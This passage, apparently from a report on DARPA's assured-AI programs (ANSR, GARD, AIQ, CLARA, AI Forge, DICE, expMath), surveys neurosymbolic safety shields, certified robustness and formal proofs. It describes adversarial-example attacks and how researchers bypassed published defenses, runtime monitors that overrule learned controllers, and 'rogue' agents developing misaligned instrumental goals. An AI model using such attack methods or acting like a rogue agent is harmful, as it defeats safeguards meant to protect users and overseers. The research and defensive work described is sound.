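DARPA launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) in June 2022 for systems that learn, whereas PROVERS and the programs around it deal with software that people write. DARPA had concluded that the learning algorithms themselves had to change. "Symbolic" here covers anything explicit that a person or program can inspect, such as a rule, an equation, a map or a short piece of code.

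### The hypothesis

At ANSR's launch, DARPA (2022) gave two reasons why highly autonomous machines were still out of reach. Machine learning from data alone was opaque and fragile, and it needed too much data and computing. Symbolic systems could be assured but could not cope with the uncertainty of the real world. ANSR's hypothesis was that closely combining the two would provide the strengths of both. The hypothesis rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

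One of DARPA's premises was that neural networks generalize poorly because they can't use background knowledge and because they treat observations as unrelated when they usually share an underlying cause. A network that looks at each video frame separately might place the same car on a road, then on a roof, then on the road again. Anyone who knows that cars stay on the ground could correct the second location.

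DARPA had also concluded from Assured Autonomy that retraining can't be relied on to repair neural networks. Engineers have built symbolic controllers from rules, equations and state machines for decades, and they can analyze these controllers and prove properties of them, as HACMS showed. But the rules never anticipate every situation, and they handle raw camera data poorly. DARPA's example was Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense by hand. Cyc had tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks.

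DARPA proposed interleaving neural and symbolic methods. During training, a computer would alternate between fitting a neural network to the data and searching for rules or equations that reproduce it, until the symbolic part stopped changing. In operation, an answer would have to agree with both parts. DARPA expected the background knowledge to make the system robust, and the symbolic part to give engineers something they could check against a specification.

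The step from explicit rules to assurance is the weakest, because adding rules to a network doesn't make the network easier to verify. If the network mistakes an ambulance for a truck, the system will apply its rule for trucks and do the wrong thing, even if that rule has been verified. Assurance follows only if the symbolic part can check or overrule the neural part wherever safety depends on it. DARPA pointed to a method from 2020 that does this for control.

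### A learner with a provable fallback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and it may try something dangerous while it learns. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a reinforcement learning method that aims to make every intermediate version of the program safe, as well as the final one.

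A policy is whatever picks an action in each state. REVEL's policy combines a neural network *f*, a simple controller *g* called the shield, and a set φ of safe states that the shield provably never leaves. In state *s*, it works like this:

*if every state that could follow f(s) is in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s).*

REVEL uses a worst-case model of the environment to determine which states could follow. It has a monitor and a trusted backup, as in the Simplex arrangement from Assured Autonomy, but it keeps improving the backup as the network learns. In Simplex, an engineer designs the backup once.

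Suppose the survey drone should fly as low as its 30-meter rule allows, because lower pictures are sharper. The first shield is the familiar control rule, which lowers the drone by 5 meters at 38 meters or above and raises it by 3 meters below that. The safe set φ is every height of at least 30 meters, and gusts move the drone by at most 3. REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** REVEL trains a network to imitate the shield, then joins the two into one policy.
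2. **Update.** The network learns by trial and error. At 36 meters it may try descending by 2. The worst gust would leave the drone at 31, so the monitor allows the move. At 34 meters the same descent could end at 29, so the shield takes over and the drone climbs. Nothing the network learns can make the drone unsafe, because this step changes neither the shield nor φ.
3. **Project.** The network learns to hover at about 33 meters, the lowest height at which the worst gust does no harm. REVEL now looks for a new shield that imitates this behavior as closely as possible but is still simple enough to prove safe. It might find the rule "below 38 meters, move by 33 − *h*", where *h* is the current height. The next height is then 33 meters plus or minus a gust, so at least 30.

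At 34 meters, the new shield lowers the drone by 1 meter, whereas the old one raised it by 3, so an intervention now reduces performance much less. In harder problems, a new shield can also have a larger safe set, so the monitor permits moves it used to block.

The shields in the experiments divided the possible states into regions and applied a linear formula in each. In the projection step, REVEL repeatedly split a region in two, fitted a safe formula to each half, and kept the result if it imitated the combined policy better. It proved safety by computing sets that contain every reachable state, much as NNV does. It never had to verify the network. This mattered because the best tools of the time failed to verify any of the networks in these experiments within half an hour.

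Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks against two standard learning methods, one penalized for unsafe behavior and the other designed for safe exploration. Each of these methods broke the safety rule in eight tasks, in one case averaging almost 10,000 violations per training run. REVEL's proofs ruled out such violations. REVEL did about as well as the penalized method, or better, on seven tasks, and beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four. In a cruise-control task, both standard methods hit the car in front. The fixed-shield version slowed down early, while the full REVEL got closer without crashing.

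The proofs took a lot of computing. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time finding new shields.

DARPA's claim that REVEL stays safe "in an unknown environment" is too strong. The researchers built a fixed worst-case model of each task by hand, and the guarantee holds only if the real environment stays within that model. A 6-meter gust would defeat the drone's new shield as easily as the old one. REVEL also receives the vehicle's true state, such as its position and speed, which a reconnaissance drone has to estimate from its sensors. For that problem DARPA had a separate precedent, 3DP3, which uses symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects are and which way they face. 3DP3 was 30 to 40% more accurate than the baseline in several cases, but this does not prove that its estimates are correct.

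### The mission and the assured region

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the organizations in each of the four technical areas.

| Technical area | Work | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Hybrid methods for perception, planning and control | University of California, Los Angeles; University of Central Florida; SRI; Monash; Carnegie Mellon; Vanderbilt; University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
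| Assurance | Proofs, other evidence and estimates of the remaining risk | SRI; Vanderbilt; University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
| Platform | Simulator, vehicle and test missions | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| Evaluation | Red-team attacks and measurement | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

Their common problem was reconnaissance in a crowded city. Soldiers now do this in person or by steering a drone and watching its video. In the ANSR mission, a soldier would only mark an area on a map. The drone would explore the area on its own, avoid collisions, and build a "common operating picture", a shared map of who and what is where, including who seems friendly, hostile or neutral. It would also carry an "effects payload", a term that can include weapons, to shorten the time between finding a target and acting. A human supervisor would control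 the use of the payload.

Phase 1 tested the parts separately in simulation. Teams working on flight received perfect information about targets, and teams working on perception could rely on a human to guide the drone safely. Phase 2 was to join the parts, and Phase 3 was to test the system in live exercises at military sites. This order was sensible for development, but it postponed the hardest problem, which is planning flights when a neural network may be wrong about where the targets are.

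DARPA asked the assurance teams to find an "assured region", the situations in which they could show that the system meets its specification, and to estimate the risk everywhere else. The region should cover as much as possible of what the mission is likely to involve. Engineers can enlarge it by improving the system or weakening the specification. For example, they might be able to prove that the system keeps its required distance from buildings in stronger winds if that distance is 5 meters instead of 10.

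*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that divides the work between proof and simulation. The researchers tested it on a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind and must not get too close to the wall or the ground. The drone finds its position by satellite and camera. For good reception and light wind, the researchers assumed that the sensors and the drone's response to commands stayed within stated limits. They proved in Lean that the control software and the filter combining the sensor readings meet their requirements. These conditions made up 53% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 47%.

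They concluded with 99.9% confidence that the drone meets its requirement in at least 99.81% of situations. Eight hours of testing the whole system without proofs gave 99.61%. The improvement is about what one would expect, because a 0.39% risk in 47% of situations comes to 0.18% overall. It also depends on sensor specifications that somebody else has to justify. Even 99.81% allows about one failure in 500 flights, far from the one-in-a-million targets common in aviation.

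ANSR's targets did not include a safety level. DARPA limited performance loss to 5%, but a system that did equally badly in every scene would meet that limit, so DARPA also set a target of a tenfold improvement over existing methods. That target is hard to interpret, because DARPA put the existing accuracy of recognizing objects in video at 60%, which can't rise tenfold. It could mean a tenfold cut in errors, from 40% to 4%, or in the time or human effort a mission takes.

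ANSR's budget was modest for such an ambitious program. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* lists $9.6 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026, about $47 million in all. The share for the research institute SRI, one of the participants, was $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Forecast International attributes the drop in 2026 to a budget reorganization and to the program probably being near its end. But DARPA's original schedule put the live exercises in a phase running from about October 2025 to January 2027, so the smallest budget came in the year they were due. Money from earlier years may have covered part of their cost.

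### What the teams built

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator, which STR and Microsoft made. A typical mission is to find a particular car in a suburb while staying out of forbidden zones, possibly in snow, fog or wind. The simulator supplies camera images and symbolic clues. For example, if the area has several blue cars of the same model, the mission file may identify the target by the white single-door garage to its right. An algorithm that uses only the images can't tell the cars apart, so the design favors the combination of neural and symbolic AI that ANSR was looking for. The first evaluation used more than 9,000 variations of these scenarios.

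The most detailed published test in this simulator comes from Monash University in Australia. Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *NEUSIS*, gave a drone five minutes to find cars such as "a red SUV" in an area of 500 by 500 meters, with probabilities for where each might be. Their system has three parts:

- **Perception.** A large language model writes a short program that calls vision networks to find objects, identify their type and color, and track them. Depth measurements turn each detection into a position in space.
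- **World model.** This part keeps probabilities for the position and attributes of each object and updates them with every sighting. It also discards impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground.
- **Planning.** A constraint solver decides which areas to visit, in what order and for how long. Standard search algorithms then plan a route around obstacles and forbidden zones.

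The comparison system used YOLO-World, an object detector, and Fields2Cover, a planner that sweeps back and forth over each area. Both were originally chosen for ANSR. The researchers swapped in their own components step by step. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of targets reported, and a perfect score is 100.

| Perception | Planner | World model | Targets found | F1 of final reports |
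|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | Fields2Cover | No | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| YOLO-World | NEUSIS | No | 31.7% | 6.2 |
| NEUSIS | Fields2Cover | No | 36.2% | 24.4 |
| NEUSIS | Fields2Cover | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% | 41.3 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1 |

The world model results are the best evidence for ANSR's claim about background knowledge. With the NEUSIS planner, the world model raised the share of targets found from 40% to 62%, and a simplified version that applied only basic knowledge of the world reached 60%. With the sweeping planner, it barely changed the share found. Cai and colleagues explain that the NEUSIS planner's routes show each car from more directions, which gives the system more evidence before it reports.

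This is at least a tenfold improvement by F1 score, which rose twelvefold from a very low base, but not by the share of targets found, which doubled. The F1 score is more informative, because a system that submits many reports will find some targets by luck. Even in the full system, about 40% of the final reports did not match a real target's position, which would be a serious problem on a drone with an effects payload. The published figures also don't separate ordinary scenes from altered ones, so nobody can compare them with the 5% goal.

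Vanderbilt and SRI concentrated on planning under time pressure. In *Shrinking POMCP*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) divide the map into 20-by-20-meter cells, each with a probability that a target is there. The planner simulates many sequences of moves, with a reward for finding a target. Entering a new cell earns a smaller reward, in proportion to that cell's probability. A standard planner of this type recalculates after every move, but the Vanderbilt version follows its existing plan through unpromising cells and recalculates only when it reaches a likely one. This saves computing time and keeps the drone from wavering between distant goals. In simulation, the planner found targets significantly faster than the alternatives.

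Both systems combine neural and symbolic parts more loosely than DARPA had asked for. Neural networks interpret the images, and a symbolic world model and planner use the results, but the symbolic parts do not change how the networks learn. The experiments, all run in simulation, therefore support using explicit knowledge in a learning system but do not test the interleaved training that DARPA had proposed. NEUSIS also relied on accurate positions and a correct map of obstacles, and the researchers offer no safety proof for it.

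Outsiders can judge individual ANSR methods but can't tell whether the program as a whole met its targets. The call for proposals, the teams, the budgets, a description of the simulator and many research papers are public. New papers were still appearing in April 2026, when *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* credited ANSR among its sponsors. DARPA does not seem to have published any team's scores in the official evaluations, the red team's findings, the size of any assured region, or the results of a live exercise.

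### The dispute over scaling

In 2022 the AI industry was improving its models mainly by making them larger, up to hundreds of billions of parameters. In its case for ANSR, DARPA called this trend "not sustainable" because of the computing and data it needed. DARPA also said the trend did not suit military applications, where computing power and data are scarce and systems must be safe and auditable.

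The forecast about sustainability was wrong. Industry kept scaling, and in June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forecast International. Each contract's ceiling is more than four times ANSR's four-year budget.

Large models have also become good at symbolic work. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are one example, and *ScenicProver* describes a smaller one. Its developers spent significant time writing the proofs for an emergency-braking system by hand. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, a problem of similar complexity, in a few minutes. The ScenicProver tool generated the theorems from the contracts, and Lean checked the proofs.

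ANSR's own teams took advantage of scaling. NEUSIS uses a language model to write its perception programs, and Zhang and colleagues' system uses a large vision-language model to recognize attributes it was not specially trained on. SRI is building its TrinityNS framework from foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) and logic programming. DARPA had been right that people could not write down enough common sense by hand, but it did not foresee how much of it large models would learn from data. Its own teams ended up using these models as a source of common sense.

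Models can now also be corrected without retraining. The Collins team on PROVERS greatly improved Codex's contracts by giving it written rules. There is no guarantee that a model will follow such rules, so the team also ran a verifier.

Defenders of the hybrid approach reply that a very capable model can still lack assurance. If a model identifies 99 vehicles out of 100, that score doesn't show which vehicle it will get wrong or how it will do in a different city. Cai and colleagues add that large end-to-end models are hard to interpret when they fail and lack an explicit record of the state of the world. With NEUSIS, an engineer can look up which sightings led to a report. Forecast International argues that commercial companies have other priorities and have left this gap for DARPA to fill. DARPA evidently still agrees, since *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering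 (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) presents a newer program with a similar aim.

The need for assurance grows as people have less time to check a machine's recommendations. Critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). It also applies to ANSR, because the program relied on a supervising human to control the drone's payload.

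This reply is right about large models, but it doesn't show that hybrids do better. REVEL has proofs but requires the vehicle's true state as input, while NEUSIS works from camera images but has no proofs. No published ANSR result seems to combine proofs with camera input, which was the point of the program. Large models may even be the easiest way to achieve this, because one could write a small controller and its proof without being part of the control loop itself.

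The other defense of ANSR is that a small drone can carry only a modest computer, and an enemy may jam its link to a larger one. The Monash researchers faced a version of this problem and saved computing by storing the programs that the language model wrote and reusing them on similar missions. That supports DARPA's concern, but it also suggests a partial solution, because a large model can write a short program before takeoff for the drone to run. The vision networks still have to run during the flight.

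## Guarantees for AI models in general, 2019–2026

Nobody could specify what TaxiNet should do with every image, but engineers could still require the aircraft to stay near the centerline. A model that labels satellite photographs or answers an analyst's questions isn't part of a vehicle, so any guarantee has to be about the model itself. DARPA began looking for such guarantees in February 2019, when it announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program.

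### GARD and the defenses that broke

The "deception" in the program's name refers to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that tiny changes can have large effects because a network adds up so many inputs. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of TaxiNet's 216,000 input numbers, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each input by 0.004, about one brightness step out of 255, always in the direction that raises the sum. The sum goes up by 216,000 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 8.6. Random changes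 of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.02. To find the right directions in a deep network, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each input.

Under its first program manager, Hava Siegelmann, GARD had three parts: a theory of when a model can be defended, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test those defenses. Like CRASH in 2010, the program took inspiration from the immune system.

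Defenses at the time tended to fail once someone attacked them seriously. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. One such defense is to round the pixel values first. A small change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack has no direction to follow. But the network is as fragile as before, and the attacker can find directions that work well enough by ignoring the rounding step only when computing the gradient. If a defense resizes the picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many resizings.

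Researchers then began testing their defenses against attacks designed for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still bypassed 13 more published defenses that had been tested this way. The designers' attacks had been too weak or had aimed at the wrong part of the defense.

GARD's test platform, Armory, addressed part of this problem. A researcher names a dataset, a model, an attack and a defense in one file, and Armory runs the experiment in a standard software environment so that others can repeat it and compare results. But a defense that withstands a fixed set of attacks may still fail against a new one, and a proof is needed to rule that out.

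### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) published a proof of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The paper appeared in the same month that DARPA announced GARD, so it did not result from that program.

Take any classifier *f*. The smoothed classifier *g* makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has *f* label them all and returns the most common label. The noise in each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If *p* is more than one half, then *g* provably gives the same label to every picture within the distance

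*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a fraction *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and *f* labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "truck". Sampling gives only an estimate of *p*, but with 99.9% confidence *p* is at least 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so *R* is about 0.57.

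When the picture moves, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves too. The proof works because the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*, the probability of "truck" can't fall below Φ(2.29 − *d*/0.25), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This lower bound is 90% for a move of 0.25, 61% for 0.5, and 50% for 0.57, where the guarantee ends.

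The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of *f*, so it applies to a network of any size, whereas the verification tools of Assured Autonomy had to trace the calculation layer by layer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier labeled 49% of the test pictures correctly with a certified distance of at least 0.5. Without an attack, it labeled 67% correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of its type, so the noise reduces accuracy somewhat.

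A distance of 0.57 is also small. A sticker covering 10 by 10 pixels affects 300 color values, and the guarantee allows each to change by 0.57/√300, or about 0.033. That is about eight brightness steps out of 255, so the black and white stickers on the stop sign are far outside the guarantee.

Levine and Feizi (2020) adapted the idea to stickers in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their classifier labels a picture 32 pixels wide by taking a vote among 32 overlapping vertical bands, each 4 pixels wide. A sticker 5 pixels wide touches at most 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 bands. If "truck" has 22 votes and "car" has 4, the worst sticker switches 8 votes from "truck" to "car", and "truck" still wins 14 to 12. This certificate involves no random sampling, but engineers have to assume a maximum sticker size.

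Both methods need a measure of how much an attacker has changed the input, which is harder to define for language models. Adding the single word "not" to a request should change the answer, while adding a long paragraph of flattery should not. GARD's main examples were images, video and speech, but the models that became most important during the program mostly handle text.

### AI Quantified

In 2024 DARPA announced AI Quantified (AIQ), a program on the capabilities of AI models. Its hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee whether a model has a capability, for anything from a single problem to a whole class of problems.

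Tests give a limited guarantee. If a model adds 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of two-digit numbers without a mistake, its error rate on such sums is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate it would add all 1,000 correctly less than 5% of the time. The test doesn't establish whether the model can add six-digit numbers. To predict that mathematically, someone would have to derive the model's error rate on untested kinds of problems from facts about its design and training.

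*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a very simple model doing in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from examples in the input without retraining. Each task was a different linear relation between inputs and outputs. A model trained on few distinct relations memorizes them, but with enough of them it learns to work out a new relation from the examples. The transition is sharp, and the formula predicts where it occurs. The last author, Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard, appears to be one of AIQ's performers, although the work began before the program made awards.

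This is the kind of result AIQ needs, because it gives the conditions under which a capability will appear, without anyone having to test for it first. But the model is a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and its data are random numbers with a known distribution. Nobody can describe the text used to train a commercial model that exactly.

### CLARA

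DARPA's most recent attempt, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), relies on logic. The call, published in February 2026, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. A CLARA system should therefore produce each answer with a proof that someone with no training in logic, such as a compliance officer, can follow.

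Grosof, CLARA's program manager, points to a 2015 pilot that used logical rules to check compliance with a Federal Reserve regulation on banks. The rules were about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process of the time and gave about a hundredth as many false alarms. The pilot used only rules, and the hard part of CLARA is keeping these advantages when some components learn from data.

Industry usually attaches a reasoning program to a language model. DARPA considers this "tack-on" approach to assurance limited in important ways. According to its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a tacked-on reasoner usually answers requests from the model, whereas CLARA requires the model's own training and inference to be based on reasoning.

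The objection is right about systems in which the language model controls what it sends to the reasoner and what it does with the reply, because an answer that bypasses the reasoner goes unchecked. The objection is weaker where every output must pass an outside checker, as with Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries and the Collins team's contracts. Such checking works well for code and proofs, which a computer can check against a formal statement. But CLARA's intended uses include logistics, wargaming and the choice of military targets, where correctness depends on facts about the world that no checker has.

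One of Grosof's examples of learning based on rules is DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic rules. In a standard demonstration, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them, but the training data give only the sum. Suppose the correct sum is 8. The network gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 3 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. The rule finds two ways to get 8 and adds their probabilities:

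0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Training raises this figure by adjusting the network through the rule, so the network learns to read digits without any labeled digits. An engineer can check each step from the digits to the sum, but a proof of the sum still depends on the network having read the digits correctly. ANSR's combination of learning and rules has the same weakness.

Probabilities also increase the computation that reasoning requires. A full probability distribution over 600 true-or-false statements needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, or more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the distribution needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, numbers. One prospective bidder pointed out that the groups are often unknown and may change. DARPA replied that learning them is one of the program's technical challenges and need not make the computation as hard as before.

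CLARA lasts two years, and its targets are demanding:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full | Full |
| Error rate | No higher than the best existing system | No higher than the best existing system |
| Kinds of AI in one approach | At least one learning and one reasoning | At least two learning and one reasoning |
| Computing time must grow no faster than a polynomial | For producing answers | For producing answers and for training |
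| Training data needed | – | Less than the best existing system |

Each team proposes its own problem and the existing system to beat, so a team could choose an easy problem. Independent evaluators check the results. As a partial safeguard against easy problems, they also write scenarios for two hackathons in which teams have to combine their tools.

DARPA caps each award at $2 million across both phases, and teams must pay for computing out of it. Teams may use language models as components, but DARPA won't supply them. The award is enough for theory and small prototypes but far too little to train a large model with reasoning built in, so even a successful team would not show whether its method works at that scale.

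Grosof gives the example of a targeting system with a built-in rule against striking too close to a school bus. A bidder asked how the rule would work when a network can give only a probability that a bus is there, and at what probability the system should allow a strike. DARPA answered that CLARA systems should reason about the probabilities, for instance by putting upper and lower bounds on them. This would help with uncertain estimates, but people still have to choose the acceptable risk.

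DARPA planned to make the awards by June 16, 2026, and start work on June 22. On that schedule, the first phase would end in September 2027. DARPA does not seem to have announced any recipients yet.

### "Misalignment of machine actions and human interests"

AIQ and CLARA belong to DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. The Information Innovation Office ran most of the earlier programs, including HACMS, Assured Autonomy, GARD, ANSR and PROVERS. On May 20, 2026, DARPA renamed the Information Innovation Office the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), reviving the name of a predecessor from the agency's early decades in computing. Its director, Patrick Lincoln, said the name reflects a focus on the first principles of computing (DARPA, 2026).

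A month later the office issued a general call for research ideas, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026). One of its aims for AI is to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". Under its old name, the office had aimed more broadly to reduce "the threats posed by AI systems" and make AI trustworthy under attack, according to DARPA's *About the Information Innovation Office*. The new wording covers a system that does harm without any attacker. The call also names formal methods as DARPA's preferred way to make software resilient, but it does not connect them to misalignment. It sets no budget or targets for the misalignment aim, and researchers can submit ideas until June 2027.

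Two newer programs come close to the aim, though neither seems to have announced an award. DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge in June 2026 to pay university teams for work on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The control research includes groundwork for keeping meaningful human control over more capable future systems, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Awards last 12 months and are capped at $1.5 million each in the first round, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. The first round had closed by late August. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists challenges for the second round, including controlling AI systems that do research on their own and checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise.

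The other program, Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), belongs to IPTO itself and took proposals until August 25, 2026, according to Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026). It concerns teams of AI agents that coordinate without a central controller. DARPA wants these teams to withstand "rogue" agents that develop misaligned instrumental goals (instrumental goals are those adopted as a means to another end). Controls on each agent are meant to keep the whole group aligned with the commander's intent.

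DARPA began funding one small project directly on alignment before IPTO's call. AE Studio, the company running it, advertised it to alignment researchers in *AICRAFT* (2026). AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each an engineering team for two weeks to test a risky idea. Each researcher would contribute about four hours for $1,000, and the best pilot might continue for three months. Applications closed in March 2026, and AE Studio does not seem to have published any results.

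A reader of the advertisement objected that aligning AI with a military would only help it build more dangerous systems. Defenders answered that the project was basic research and that the department would build AI with or without alignment researchers. This is a reasonable case for taking part, but it doesn't settle whose interests the AI should serve. DICE's standard is the commander's intent, which is much narrower than the "human interests" in IPTO's call.

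## Defense funding of AI for mathematics and the expMath program

AIQ depends on theorems about neural networks that nobody has proved yet, and much other military research also needs new mathematics. In 2025 DARPA announced Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), a program to speed up mathematical research by paying universities to build an AI collaborator for research mathematicians. The office that ran HACMS and Assured Autonomy also runs expMath, but this program does not aim to protect a military system. In *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), bidders asked whether DARPA would consider applications such as software verification. The agency said no and that the program was about pure mathematics.

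### Why the military pays for pure mathematics

DARPA's solicitation *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) claims in a footnote that mathematics "arguably won World War II" through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma cipher. It also lists future benefits, including faster factoring of large numbers, more precise climate models, effective quantum computing, and theories of cybersecurity that work for large systems.

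Factoring is the clearest case, because much of the world's encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. No publicly known method can do this in a reasonable time for a 600-digit number. Whoever found one could read many other people's messages, so a government would rather learn of it from its own researchers than from an adversary. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, relayed a Washington Post report that technology firms were hurrying to upgrade their encryption after NSA warnings about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. The aggregator labels the story a rumor, but it describes the kind of surprise that worries a defense agency.

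The argument is weaker for the other items. A theorem can go unused for decades, and the program does not direct mathematicians toward climate or food security. DARPA hopes that faster mathematics will prove useful in some field.

Defense agencies had supported proof assistants since LCF in the 1970s, usually for work on computer programs. In 2014 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Steve Awodey at Carnegie Mellon for work on homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics that suits proof assistants well. The theory treats a proof that two things are equal as a path between two points. Under its main axiom, mathematical structures that match in every relevant respect count as equal, so a theorem about one representation of numbers carries over to any equivalent representation. In most proof assistants, someone has to write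 extra proofs to transfer the theorem.

### Two bottlenecks and a test

DARPA attributes the slow pace of mathematics mainly to two kinds of labor. Mathematicians first have to break a problem into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove the theorem. The best lemmas are general enough to reuse, and DARPA counts good definitions among them. They then have to prove each lemma, which is slow and error-prone. Andrew Wiles, for example, needed more than a year to repair a gap in his first proof of Fermat's last theorem.

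A proof assistant would catch such a gap, but someone must first translate the mathematics into its language. Translating one page by hand takes an expert from a day to several weeks, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

DARPA wants an AI co-author for mathematicians. A mathematician would describe a problem in English, and the AI would propose lemmas, translate them into a formal language such as Lean, prove them and translate the proofs back into English. DARPA calls the two-way translation "auto(in)formalization". It hypothesizes that automating abstraction, the search for general lemmas, will speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude.

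The program has two technical areas, and no organization may work in both. Teams in the first build the AI, and teams in the second design the tests. DARPA suggested a format for these:

1. The evaluators take a research paper or graduate textbook and remove one or more lemmas.
2. The AI has to supply the missing lemma or an equivalent one.
3. It then formalizes the lemma, proves it and states the proof in English.

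The target is to succeed on 90% of the problems in a hundredth of the time that a graduate student needs to redo the work by hand. DARPA asked for tests in three fields, each with a famous problem: partial differential equations (the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers) and computational complexity (whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly). Evaluations take place every six months for 36 months. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on January 1, 2026, and strongly encouraged open-source licenses.

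Removing a lemma from a published paper is a convenient way to make a test, because the paper supplies the answer. But an AI may have seen the paper in training. DARPA requires a plan to address this, which will be hard to carry out with commercial models trained on most of the web. The test also rewards an AI for recovering the author's lemma, and gives little indication of whether a lemma the AI came up with itself would be useful.

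DARPA promises that expMath will produce an AI co-author, but its answers to bidders say the evaluations focus on fully automated systems. It told one bidder, "We are not studying collaborative dynamics." Human subjects are included only to confirm that the AI is faster.

### One theorem, from draft to checked proof

Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, describe software from the expMath team at New York University (NYU) and walk through a small example. An author has written a definition and a theorem:

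- *d* divides *n* if *n* = *dk* for some *k*.
- If *d* divides *n*, then *d* ≤ *n*.

The theorem was that if *d* divides *n*, then *d* is less than or equal to *n*. This holds for 3 and 12, for example, but fails when *n* is 0. Lea's first formal definition used all the integers, including negative ones, so the author changed it to the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lea then reported that the theorem was false and gave a machine-checked refutation. Every number *d* divides 0, because 0 = *d* × 0, so 5 divides 0 even though 5 is greater than 0. The author added the condition that *n* is at least 1, and Lea proved the corrected theorem.

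One way to decompose the corrected theorem is into two lemmas. If *dk* is positive, then *k* is positive, because *k* = 0 would make the product zero. And if *k* is positive, then *d* ≤ *dk*. Since *n* = *dk*, the two together give the result. In Lean, this becomes:

```lean
theorem factor_pos (d k : ℕ) (h : 0 < d * k) : 0 < k :=
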